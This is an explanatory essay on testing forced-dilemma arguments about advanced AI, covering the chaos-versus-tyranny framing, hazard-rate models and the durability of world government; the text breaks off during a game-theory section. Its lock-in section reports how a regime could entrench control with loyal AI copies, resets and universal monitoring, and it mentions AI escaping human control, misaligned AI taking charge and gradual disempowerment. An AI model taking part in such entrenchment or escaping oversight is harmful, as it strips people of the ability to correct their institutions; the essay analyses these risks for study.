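# How to evaluate forced-dilemma arguments about advanced AI

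## What a forced-dilemma argument is and how to write one out

A forced-dilemma argument is an argument that only two outcomes can last, so people must choose one to avoid the other. The form is common in debates about advanced AI, where both outcomes tend to be extreme. Some people argue that one group must stop every rival AI project or everyone will die. Others argue that the world must accept total surveillance or face destruction, or that a government must centralise AI development before humans lose control of the technology. Some of these arguments may well be right, but anyone who accepts one has agreed to something drastic, so each is worth checking carefully.

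Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at it. A *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government or an AI system that nobody could overrule. In a *multipolar world*, several states, firms or AI systems hold power and none can overrule the rest. The world is multipolar now, but many dilemmas about AI rest on the claim that it can't stay that way once somebody builds superintelligence.

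The *middle outcomes* are all the arrangements that the speaker claims cannot last, whether or not they fall between the two extremes. Examples include rival AI companies under national law, a treaty with inspectors, and a handful of states that each hold powerful AI and deter one another.

### The five premises

A forced dilemma may take one sentence to say aloud, with most of its premises unstated. To test it, we write it out in full, calling the worse extreme A and the better one B.

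1. Horizon: the claim covers a definite period, from now until some date T.
2. Exhaustiveness: throughout that period the world is in A, in B, or in one of the middle outcomes on a stated list. Nothing else is possible.
3. Collapse: every middle outcome on the list turns into A or B before T, and neither extreme turns back into a middle outcome.
4. Ranking: A is worse than B.
5. Price: people can reach B, and avoiding A is worth what it costs them.

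The conclusion is that people should pay the price and bring about B.

This argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. If the world can only be in A, B or a listed middle outcome, and every middle outcome has gone by T and stays gone, then at T the world is in A or B. The remaining premises are that B is better than A, that people can reach B, and that reaching it is worth what it takes. Someone who accepts all of these premises has no good grounds for rejecting the conclusion. A person who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they achieve can still object, but that objection disputes the last premise. A critic therefore has to find a premise that is false, or at least poorly supported.

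The complaint "false dilemma" can mean either of two objections. A critic may name an outcome missing from the list, which challenges the exhaustiveness premise, or argue that an outcome on the list would last, which challenges the collapse premise. Most speakers merge the two premises, but this report separates them because the objections need different evidence.

The argument needs a time horizon because no political arrangement lasts forever. Without a date, "the middle cannot last" is true of every arrangement, including B.

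Price is the premise that speakers most often skip. Suppose that v(A) and v(B) are the values of the two extremes, that the world ends up in B with probability p if people try for it and with probability q if they don't, and that trying costs C. If A and B really are the only places to end up, the attempt is worth making when

(p − q) × (v(B) − v(A)) > C.

A speaker who describes in detail how terrible A would be has argued only that v(B) − v(A) is large, and still has to address p, q and C. If the attempt would usually fail, or if B is likely to come about anyway, p − q is small. An attempt that provoked a war could even push p below q, and then it would be unjustified however much better B is than A.

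### Impossible, unlikely to last, or tending towards

People state the collapse premise at three strengths. They can easily argue for a weak version and then draw a conclusion that requires the strong one.

The strongest version of the claim is that a lasting middle is *impossible*, meaning that no middle outcome can survive to T. Only this version makes the argument above valid as written. It is also the easiest to refute, since a critic only has to show that one middle outcome could survive.

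A more modest speaker claims that the middle is *unlikely to last*. The choice is then a gamble, and the right advice depends on how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. To use invented numbers, suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 40 and a lasting middle is worth 100. Suppose also that people can get B with certainty and without giving up anything else. If they stay in the middle instead, it lasts with probability m, and otherwise the world falls into A or B with equal probability. Staying is then worth 100m + 20(1 − m), which is more than 40 whenever m is above one quarter. The speaker could therefore be right that the middle will probably collapse, even with a chance of almost 75%, and still be wrong to recommend B.

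Different values can also favor leaving the middle. If A is extinction, and someone values it at −1,000 on the same scale, staying in the middle is the better bet only if the middle has at least about a 90% chance of lasting. A forced dilemma can be good advice even when collapse isn't certain, but someone has to estimate roughly how likely collapse is and how bad each extreme would be.

The weakest version is that the middle *tends towards* one extreme or the other. This describes a pressure but gives no date or probability. A garden tends towards weeds, but a persistent gardener can maintain it for fifty years. A tendency alone implies only that the middle needs upkeep, so the next question is what that upkeep requires.

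### A worked example: chaos or tyranny

In one family of these arguments, the two options are chaos and tyranny. If everyone has powerful technology, the result is catastrophe, but the control that would prevent it leads to oppression. Three well-known speakers have used almost the same dilemma, and they give different advice.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about civilisational risk, set out the dilemma in two long interviews in August 2022. The page for The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) outlines his argument that as technology grows more powerful, people's capacities to create and to destroy both grow exponentially. Two of the most likely results are a chaotic breakdown and an oppressive system of control that develops in response. Schmachtenberger calls these *attractors*, a mathematical term for a state, or set of states, that a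 system settles towards from many different starting points. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the writer Benjamin Life says: "the obvious cure for each failure drives you toward the other." People build the system of control to escape chaos, then let the chaos back in when they try to escape that control. Schmachtenberger advises looking for a third attractor.

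Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, presented the pair in an April 2025 TED talk. In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of that talk, he draws two axes. Along the "let it rip" axis, AI's power spreads to individuals, businesses and developing countries through open-source models and deregulation, and the probable outcome is chaos. Along the "lock it down" axis, a few trusted companies or states hold the power, and a probable outcome is dystopia. Harris recommends a narrow path between the two, where power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

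Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, describes the choice in biblical terms as one between the Antichrist and Armageddon. Armageddon, the final battle in the Book of Revelation, stands for destruction by nuclear weapons, engineered disease or AI. The Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, stands for a totalitarian world state, whether run by a person or a system. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Thiel gave four private lectures on the theme in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them in Rome in March 2026. He had already made the core of the argument in a 2023 talk at Oxford, quoted in The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*, where he suggested that people should perhaps fear the one-world state more than Armageddon.

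Here are the three positions in the five-premise form.

| Premise | Schmachtenberger | Harris | Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The next decades | No date | This century |
| Exhaustiveness | Rejects it: the two attractors are likely, and a third may exist | Rejects it: a narrow path exists | Rejects it: people can find a third way |
| Collapse | Each cure drives towards the other failure | Spreading power probably brings chaos; concentrating it risks dystopia | Fear of catastrophe leads people to accept a world state |
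| Ranking | Both are failures | Both are bad outcomes that no one wants | Worry about both, but more about the world state |
| Price | Even a benevolent dictatorship doesn't work | Nobody deserves trust with that much power | A world state costs freedom and may not prevent Armageddon |
| Advice | Look for a third arrangement | Follow the narrow path | Resist world government and keep developing technology |

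None of the three accepts all five premises. Each presents a dilemma to argue for a way out of it. To turn the same material into a true forced dilemma, someone has to insist that there is no third arrangement and then rank the extremes. If they rank catastrophe as worse, because nobody recovers from extinction, the argument leads to global control. Thiel attributes that conclusion to the 1946 slogan "one world or none" and to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If they rank tyranny as worse, the same first three premises lead to leaving the technology free and accepting the danger. Most of the disagreement about what to do therefore comes from how people rank the extremes and whether they think a third option exists, rather than from how they describe the extremes.

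Thiel has thought about this point of logic more explicitly than the other two. In an interview for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he said that "one world or none" sounds both exclusive and exhaustive, and since nobody wants no world, the listener chooses one world. "Antichrist or Armageddon" sounds like two bad options, so the listener looks for a third. This is a persuasive account of how people hear the two phrases. The biblical version also draws attention to the danger of a totalitarian state, which is easy to miss in a pleasant phrase like "one world". But rewording the dilemma doesn't change whether a third option exists, because that depends on which arrangements would last.

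Thiel's ranking has a different weakness. He told the Hoover interviewer that people should worry about both dangers and give priority to the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". That is a reason to spend more effort on a neglected danger, but the ranking premise is about which outcome is worse. Some of his other arguments do bear on that. A world state would have no outside power to check it and no other country to escape to, and it would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop dangerous AI. He adds that it might fail to stop dangerous AI, so that the world would get tyranny first and Armageddon afterwards. This last claim matters most, because if it is true, the price premise fails: people would accept tyranny and still not be safe. Thiel offers it as a reading of the order of events in biblical prophecy, together with a guess that the AI might go wrong even under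 a world government. He doesn't explain why effective global policing would fail.

### What the speakers show about the middle

All three hold that there is little room between the extremes. This is a weaker form of the collapse premise, and people repeat it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Schmachtenberger describes the most definite mechanism. In organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, he uses the plough to show what happens to a people who decline a useful technology. Some cultures that believed in the spirit of the buffalo would not castrate and whip an animal to make it pull. Their neighbours did, grew more food, had more children and got through bad years more easily. Schmachtenberger says that once a technology gives a competitive advantage, it becomes "obligate", meaning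 that whoever goes without it, or without something comparable, loses to those who have it. He presents the story as a thought experiment and says it didn't happen in exactly this way anywhere.

The plough example is a good reason to doubt any middle outcome that depends on one group's voluntary restraint, but a much weaker reason to expect one of the two attractors. The societies that took up the plough did not destroy the world or unite it under one ruler. They remained many rival societies for thousands of years, which is a multipolar world. To conclude that adoption leads to catastrophe, we also need the claim that destructive power is now growing faster than people's ability to contain it. The plough example can't establish that claim, though it may well be true of some technologies.

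Harris argues mostly by listing harms. If AI spreads without limits, he expects many deepfakes, more fraud, more attacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to dangerous biology. If a few players hold it, he expects surveillance and an unprecedented concentration of wealth and power, and he asks whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. These dangers are plausible at the far end of each axis, but "narrow" is a claim about the positions in between, and we learn little about those from his list. A country might license the few most powerful models and leave the rest open, and nothing in the talk shows that it would slide to one end or the other.

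Harris's own diagram slightly weakens his argument. It has two axes, so every policy is a point on a plane, and a society could in principle spread some of AI's powers widely while tightly controlling others. But the talk treats the options as points on a line with a bad outcome at each end.

Harris's historical examples also count in favour of a wider path. He cites the nuclear test ban, the restraint that countries including the US and China have shown over editing inheritable human genes, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In each case, he says, a race or a disaster looked inevitable, and governments coordinated once the danger was clear. He concedes that AI is much harder. Still, someone who offers these precedents is claiming at most that the middle tends to collapse. Harris calls the word "inevitable" a self-fulfilling prophecy and wants people to say "difficult" instead.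 His first proposed steps are small, such as product liability for AI developers, limits on AI companions for children and stronger protection for whistleblowers. But in his talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, he also calls chaos an "endgame attractor", which implies something much more final than a probable outcome.

The most direct challenge to Thiel came from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, recorded in February 2024, that disorder was the greater risk. Cowen pointed to the Balkans and the Middle East, where it is hard to imagine any single power ruling much territory, and asked why anyone should expect totalitarianism on a world scale. Thiel replied that he had expected chaotic terrorism everywhere after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but there was less of it than he feared, and governments passed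 the Patriot Act, tracked money closely and monitored people much more. He said even a secret Swiss bank account had become hard to keep. In his 2025 lectures, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel also named tax treaties, financial surveillance and the machinery of sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system".

That is real evidence of a drift in one area of life over about twenty years. It supports "tends towards" but falls far short of supporting "impossible", and a shared system for tracking payments is much less than a world state.

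Cowen then asked which variables one should watch to judge whether the West will go on muddling through. Thiel replied that he did not think it was really an empirical question, and later called it "somewhat analytic". Thiel is partly right, because a long record of survival is poor evidence about a new danger. But whether a political order will last the century is a question about what will happen, so some observations must be relevant to it, or the premise that it will collapse would have no support either.

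A theologian writing for USC Dornsife reads Thiel as placing the only possible balance in the *katechon*, the unexplained restraining force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Yet Thiel told Cowen that he puts little weight on the katechon because it is provisional, somewhat unstable, and always at risk of turning into the Antichrist. He thinks anti-communism served as the katechon during the Cold War and then became a project for governing the world. These remarks put Thiel much closer to a true forced dilemma than his talk of a third way suggests. According to Reason, he offers no "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist, only a call for people to think and choose.

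Lichtenberg also notes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist, a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination, fits the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That suggests a motive for the argument, but a convenient argument can still be sound, so it doesn't count against any of the five premises. Lichtenberg's other complaint is that if the people who regulate AI are the Antichrist's foot soldiers, nobody can discuss a particular rule in good faith. This one does bear on the premises. A speaker who counts every inspection regime or treaty as an early stage of tyranny has made the collapse premise true by definition, because no middle outcome could count against it.

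Harris himself acknowledges that the pair also leaves out some outcomes. His contrast assumes that somebody can control AI's power, which he doubts. An AI system that escapes human control need not cause scattered chaos or serve a human tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that also avoids both extremes. As AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, institutions stop depending on human participation and so lose their reason to serve human interests. People could permanently lose their influence without a breakdown or a dictator. That outcome would also be bad, but the pair doesn't include it, so the two options are not exhaustive.

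Harris and Thiel disagree most sharply about what fear does. Harris thinks shared fear is how we get onto the path. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race will change once people fear losing together more than they fear losing to a rival. Thiel thinks the tyrant will use shared fear to take power, by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Fear of fallout helped produce a test ban that left the world full of independent states, which supports Harris's view, and fear of terrorism helped produce the Patriot Act, which supports Thiel's.

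## Test the stability claim: how long, and against what disturbance

People who rely on the collapse premise usually argue that the middle options will collapse but assume that the extremes will last. An extreme such as world government could collapse too, so both claims need the same tests.

### What "stable" means

An *equilibrium* is a condition in which nothing is currently pushing a system to change. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, and so is a pencil balanced on its point. If somebody bumps the table, the marble rolls back and the pencil falls over. A *stable state* is a condition that a system returns to after disturbances of a stated size, over a stated period.

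The definition has to include the size of the disturbance because a hard enough bump throws the marble over the rim. Similarly, a world of rival states might recover from a border war or a financial crash, but not from one state suddenly acquiring a weapon the others can't counter. Someone who calls the middle unstable should be able to say what disturbance they expect to end it.

Some conditions last a long time without being stable. Ice in a cool box starts melting as soon as the lid closes, and nothing in the box will refreeze it, but it may keep the drinks cold all afternoon. The ice is in a slow-decaying state. An *absorbing state* is a condition that nothing ever leaves. A broken egg and an extinct species are both in absorbing states.

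Calling something unstable is uninformative unless the speaker names a period. Physicists call uranium-238 unstable because its atoms decay, yet about half of the uranium-238 that Earth started with 4.5 billion years ago is still here. A world order that lasts 300 years on average is short-lived to a historian of ancient Egypt, but more than adequate for someone choosing an AI policy for the next 30. Two people can agree on how likely the order is to fail each year and still disagree about whether it is unstable, because they have different periods in mind.

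A *hazard rate* avoids the problem. It is the chance per year that a condition ends, given that it has lasted so far.

### A three-state model

An example with invented rates shows how the reasoning works. The world can be multipolar, under central control or in catastrophe. Each year, a multipolar world has a 0.5% chance of moving to catastrophe and a 1% chance of moving to central control. For now, we assume that catastrophe and central control both last forever.

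The total hazard for the multipolar world is 1.5% a year. A condition with a constant hazard h lasts 1/h years on average, and its chance of lasting at least t years is

e^(−ht).

So the multipolar world lasts 67 years on average and has a 64% chance of lasting at least 30 years. It ends in catastrophe one time in three, because catastrophe accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 1.5% annual chance that it ends.

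In this world, the middle is certain to collapse eventually and only the two extremes can last, just as a forced-dilemma argument claims. But someone with a 30-year horizon should expect the middle to last that long, because the chance that it has collapsed doesn't reach one half until year 46.

The model also shows the strongest case for centralising. If people leave this world alone, it has a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. Setting up central control today reduces that chance to zero, but only because we assumed that central control never ends.

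Now suppose that central control lasts 50 years on average, breaking down at 2% a year and leaving the world multipolar again. Catastrophe is then the only state the world can't leave, so the world is certain to reach it eventually, and central control can only affect how soon. The annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5% in a world that stays multipolar and, in the long run, about 0.31% in one that alternates between multipolarity and central control (the smaller solution of r² − 0.035r + 0.0001 = 0). The long-run risk is no lower because a world that has avoided catastrophe for a long time still has a 63% chance of being multipolar, and so facing the 0.5% risk, in any given year.

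| Chance of having avoided catastrophe | After 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world never centralises | 86% | 61% | 0.7% |
| It centralises now, and control breaks down at 2% a year | 97% | 81% | 5% |
| It centralises now, and control lasts forever | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A control regime that doesn't last mainly delays catastrophe. Over 30 years, it lowers the risk from 14% to 3%, but over 1,000 years, catastrophe is very likely either way. The delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to build defences that will work after control ends. But then the argument depends on those defences, and the speaker should explain what they are.

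Central control might not even delay catastrophe. Suppose that one breakdown in four is a catastrophe, such as a civil war fought with advanced weapons. Central control then carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the same as the multipolar world. Thiel's suggestion that tyranny might come first and Armageddon afterwards is in effect a claim about how often breakdowns are catastrophic.

### Constant and falling hazards

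The model keeps its hazards constant, which makes eventual collapse certain, because e^(−ht) shrinks towards zero over time however small h is. People who call a disaster "only a matter of time" are relying on this arithmetic. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use it more carefully in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could fix values or institutions in place for millions of years. They point out that if society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, it will probably end up in one eventually.

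Collapse is not certain if the hazard falls quickly enough. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% of its current value each year is 0.98% in the second year and about 0.96% in the third. Over an unlimited future, the yearly hazards add up to 0.5, so the chance of never collapsing is about e^(−0.5), or 61%.

A hazard can also fall forever and still make collapse certain, if it falls too slowly. Suppose the yearly hazard after t years is 1/(100 + t). It starts at 1% and halves by year 100. But the yearly hazards add up without limit, so the chance of lasting t years, 100/(100 + t), goes to zero as t grows.

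| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 74% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Falls as 1/(100 + t) | 77% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Shrinks by 2% a year | 80% | 65% | 61% | 61% |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after 30 years, although they imply completely different distant futures. How long the world has already lasted, for instance without a nuclear war since 1945, therefore does little to settle which case applies. A single run of quiet years puts a rough upper limit on the average hazard but provides very little evidence about whether the hazard is falling.

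We can do better when there are many similar cases to compare, as there are with dictatorships. In an interview quoted in *Against immortality?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Anders Sandberg described a statistical analysis of how long authoritarian leaders stay in power. Their risk of losing power is high at first, because new dictators have many enemies. It falls as they remove rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing.

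Even a pattern like that can mislead. Suppose that half of all new dictators face a constant hazard of 10% a year and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5% and falls to about 1.6% after 30 years. It falls because nearly all the high-risk dictators have gone, not because any individual dictator has become safer.

There is only one world order, so we can't compare it with others. The most useful evidence is probably about what raises or lowers the hazard. We can also study near misses, which happen more often than collapses. If governments respond to each crisis by adding an inspection system or a direct line between leaders, and near misses then become rarer, that is some reason to think the hazard is falling. If new weapons keep arriving faster than the safeguards against them, the hazard may be constant or rising. A speaker who says the middle must eventually collapse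 is assuming that the hazard won't fall fast enough to prevent it, and should give some evidence of this kind.

### Would the extremes last?

Extinction is the easiest case. It is an absorbing state for humans, since an extinct species doesn't come back, but it may not permanently end civilisation on Earth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill judges it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

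Central control is much harder to assess. The closest historical examples are totalitarian states, and their record is short. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, but the Kim family has held North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past regimes to some combination of outside enemies, resistance at home and succession problems.

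The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether these short lives were inherent to totalitarianism or a lucky accident. In extracts from a book chapter in progress, published on Econlib (2005), he described a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime has to produce successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), the finished chapter, gave the Soviet Union as an example. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan argued that party members lost confidence in their system because people in other societies were so obviously richer and happier.

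Caplan therefore saw the main technological danger in anything that solves the succession problem, and the main political danger in movement towards world government. A world government would have no neighbours to defeat it in war or to show its officials a better life. If Caplan is right, the short lives of past regimes are poor evidence of how long a global one would last, because those regimes all had rivals.

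But succession may be less of a weakness than he thought. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that the death of an ageing autocrat usually leaves the system in place. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news release about the article, explains that dictators who keep power until they die leave behind insiders who benefit from the system and have a strong incentive to agree on a successor.

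Both accounts can be true, because they measure different things. After Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 38 years, but it killed far fewer Soviet citizens. The party's rule survived his death, but his way of ruling did not. Someone who warns of permanent tyranny should say whether they expect the ruling group or its way of ruling to last. Decades of milder one-party rule would still be bad, but v(B) would be quite different than if rule like Stalin's lasted.

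Caplan and Sandberg also disagree about what would happen if dictators stopped ageing. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Caplan puts an 80% chance on Stalin still ruling Russia today if he had not aged. Sandberg used his data to model leaders who don't age, and found that they would stay in power only about four years longer than the average of roughly 12 years. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age.

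This is the best quantitative evidence on the question, but it describes the average dictator. A commenter on *Against immortality?* replied that the danger lies in the rare exceptions. If 2% of unageing dictators could keep firm control for 1,000 years, the historical data would be too sparse to show it. The objection is fair, since every dictator in the data aged. It matters even more for a world government, where one very durable regime would be enough to create that danger.

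80,000 Hours puts the overall chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. This estimate is useful for comparing the danger with others, but it doesn't measure how long central control would last. Stable totalitarianism requires a totalitarian regime to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. The estimate could be low mainly because the first two steps are unlikely. To evaluate a forced dilemma that recommends central control, we need to estimate how likely such a regime is to entrench itself once people have set it up.

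### How AI could make control last

*Lock-in* means fixing institutions or values for a very long time, so that later people cannot change them. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail. It argues that AGI could remove, one at a time, the things that have brought down past regimes.

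The first step is to preserve the goals. A written constitution loses information, because its authors can't record what they would have thought about every future case. An AGI trained to understand the constitution could answer new questions about it, and the regime could store that AGI as a file. Digital files suffer random errors, but keeping several copies makes it possible to correct most of them. Suppose that each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire in a data centre would destroy every copy there, so the regime would also keep copies in many places.

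Perfect storage doesn't guarantee that the AGI keeps its goals while it is running. It has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several safeguards. The regime could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For a major decision, it could start up many fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned less could supervise copies that had learned more. If some idea kept corrupting the systems, a cautious regime could ban the idea and, in the extreme case, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

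Succession would no longer be a problem, because an AGI doesn't age and a backup can replace it if somebody destroys it. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

The last step is enforcement. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or join a coup. A regime with reliably loyal AI systems could give all those jobs to machines. It could even assign an AI to watch each person. According to the report, renting computer hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the price will probably fall a long way. MacAskill thinks a regime might eventually not need to watch anyone, because it could design new citizens who wanted to obey.

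From these steps Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution that already had unchallenged military and economic dominance could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years. They are most confident about preserving information and fending off threats, and less sure about building AI systems with the right goals and keeping those goals from drifting. They say clearly that they are claiming only that this is feasible, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would choose to do it.

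The argument depends on someone solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The report argues that a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem, because its AI systems wouldn't need to exceed human ability and, without competitors, it could accept slow, expensive safety methods. That is plausible once the regime is dominant, but much less reassuring about the period before, when a government might have to deploy AI quickly to get ahead. If alignment fails, the report predicts that misaligned AI systems will end up in charge instead of the central authority people meant to choose.

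MacAskill argues that a regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. A world government could keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This implies that the hazard would fall over time, so the arithmetic above applies. If the regime has a 90% chance of getting through each stage, it has a 35% chance of getting through 10 stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. But it would still be certain to fall eventually, because each new stage brings another 10% risk. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it must also become safer from one stage to the next. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never falling is about 81%.

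MacAskill's broader claim is also weaker than a forced dilemma requires. He calls an effect path-dependent when history could easily have gone another way, and he argues that some such effects could last about as long as civilisation does. For example, if either the US or China came to dominate the world, he thinks which one did could matter for the very long run, even if the system of government later changed dramatically. But a forced dilemma about central control requires the control itself to last, and an early dictatorship could shape the distant future even if it collapsed after 80 years.

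### Whether a singleton could hold together

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton, human or artificial, could keep its goals and parts coherent for long. If that is right, B is not a lasting outcome, and the dilemma loses one of its two options.

The essay first argues that success undermines the meaning of a goal. A ruler who sets out to protect liberty changes society, and in the new society it is no longer clear what liberty requires. The essay argues that this has happened to the American idea of liberty since the eighteenth century, and predicts that advanced AI will make such shifts much faster.

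Assadi's partial answer in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is that if AGI systems drift from their goals, people may be able to reset them to an earlier state. That would repair a corrupted goal, but it wouldn't help when the goal is intact and the world has changed so much that nobody can tell how to apply it. *AGI and Lock-in* has a better answer to this harder problem. The regime could slow change by refusing to investigate new technologies or ideas. This might well work on Earth for a very long time, but it would also make central control much less attractive, since people would give up most future discoveries to keep it. Someone who relies on this answer should lower v(B) accordingly.

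The essay also argues that the parts of a singleton would come into conflict with one another. A world government needs armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each would want more resources and independence. Countries often unite against an outside enemy, but a singleton has none, so its factions would compete for power and sometimes go to war.

Caplan predicts the opposite, that a regime without rivals would last longer because nobody could conquer it or tempt its officials. Both effects seem real, and it is hard to know which would be stronger. The Soviet collapse is some evidence for Caplan, since having a powerful rival did not hold the country together. But that rival also gave Soviet officials the unflattering comparison he describes, so the case can't show what would have happened without a rival.

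The reply for a singleton that runs on AI is that its parts need not have separate ambitions. Officials in a human ministry want promotions and bigger budgets, but copies of one well-aligned AGI might want only what the whole institution wants, and could defer to a central authority whenever they disagreed. This is a strong reply if alignment works almost perfectly. If it works only fairly well, each copy will learn different things in its own job, and small differences could grow into factions. Frequent resets and mutual supervision would help, but nobody has run an institution like this, so we don't know how much.

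The essay's most technical argument comes from mathematical logic. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to design an AI that could prove it would keep its values and cooperate with its copies. The essay says that they failed and gave up, and presents this as evidence that stable agency may be impossible.

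That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorems limit what a system can prove, and a regime can survive without proof that it will. It needs a low risk of collapse, preferably one that falls over time. Aircraft designers can't prove that an engine will never fail, but they can test it, add a second engine and inspect both regularly. The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* are similarly practical. The researchers' failure is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a singleton with guaranteed values, but it is weak evidence that a singleton couldn't last 1,000 years.

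So neither side has settled the question. The essay identifies real sources of drift and division but doesn't indicate how quickly they would act. Finnveden and his co-authors describe plausible ways to suppress them, but assume a regime that already dominates the world and has solved alignment. The historical record is still the better guide to how long a human government that merely uses AI for surveillance would last, and it suggests decades rather than millennia.

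### The same tools in a multipolar world

Much of the technology that could preserve a singleton could also preserve a middle outcome. MacAskill, for example, describes treaties that AGI would enforce. Two countries would agree on terms, then each would build its military and police AI systems to obey them. Each side would need a way to verify the other's systems, and he thinks future methods for reading an AI's internal workings could make this possible in principle.

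He also considers a world in which defence is much easier than attack. No country could conquer another, so the balance of power could last indefinitely. He concedes that such periods have always been temporary, since attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches. But if technological progress ends while defenders still have the advantage, no new weapon will take it away. Assadi likewise lists strong defence, strong coordination between states, and world government as conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressures from deciding the future.

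Anyone who says that AI will make central control permanent, but that a multipolar world must still collapse, has to explain why AI systems could enforce a dictator's constitution for 1,000 years but couldn't enforce a treaty for as long. One possible explanation is that a dominant regime can install its AI systems without anyone's consent, whereas rival states would have to reach an agreement, and verify it, while each still feared that another was about to pull ahead.

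## Test whether competition really destroys the middle

Most claims that the middle must collapse rest on the fear that a rival is about to pull ahead. The reasoning is that each party to a shared restraint would gain by breaking it, so the restraint fails and the parties compete until one wins or all lose. Competition does sometimes work like this, depending on how much a party can gain by cheating, how soon the others notice, and what they can still do about it.

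### Hobbes and the case for a sovereign

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government, roughly equal in strength because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Some want what others have. A person who wants only to be left alone can't tell who is dangerous, so striking first looks like the safest policy, and everyone else can work that out too. Promises don't help, because whoever keeps one first has no guarantee that the other side will too. Hobbes concluded that to avoid a war of everyone against everyone, people must hand their power to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

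Hobbes also noticed an exception. Kings have no ruler above them, and he described them as permanently armed and watching one another across their borders, but he didn't call for a world sovereign. He wrote that their rivalry doesn't cause the misery that rivalry among individuals does, because kings protect their subjects' work. States are also much harder to destroy than people. Anyone who applies Hobbes to AI therefore has to argue that AI will make states or companies about as vulnerable as individual people.

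*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a modern version of the fear. Developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Officials might then tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### When rivals can keep a bargain

Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For two AI developers, cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed safety rule. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff R. If both defect, each gets a smaller payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, which is larger than R, and the cooperator gets the worst payoff. If they play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get P, although both would prefer R.

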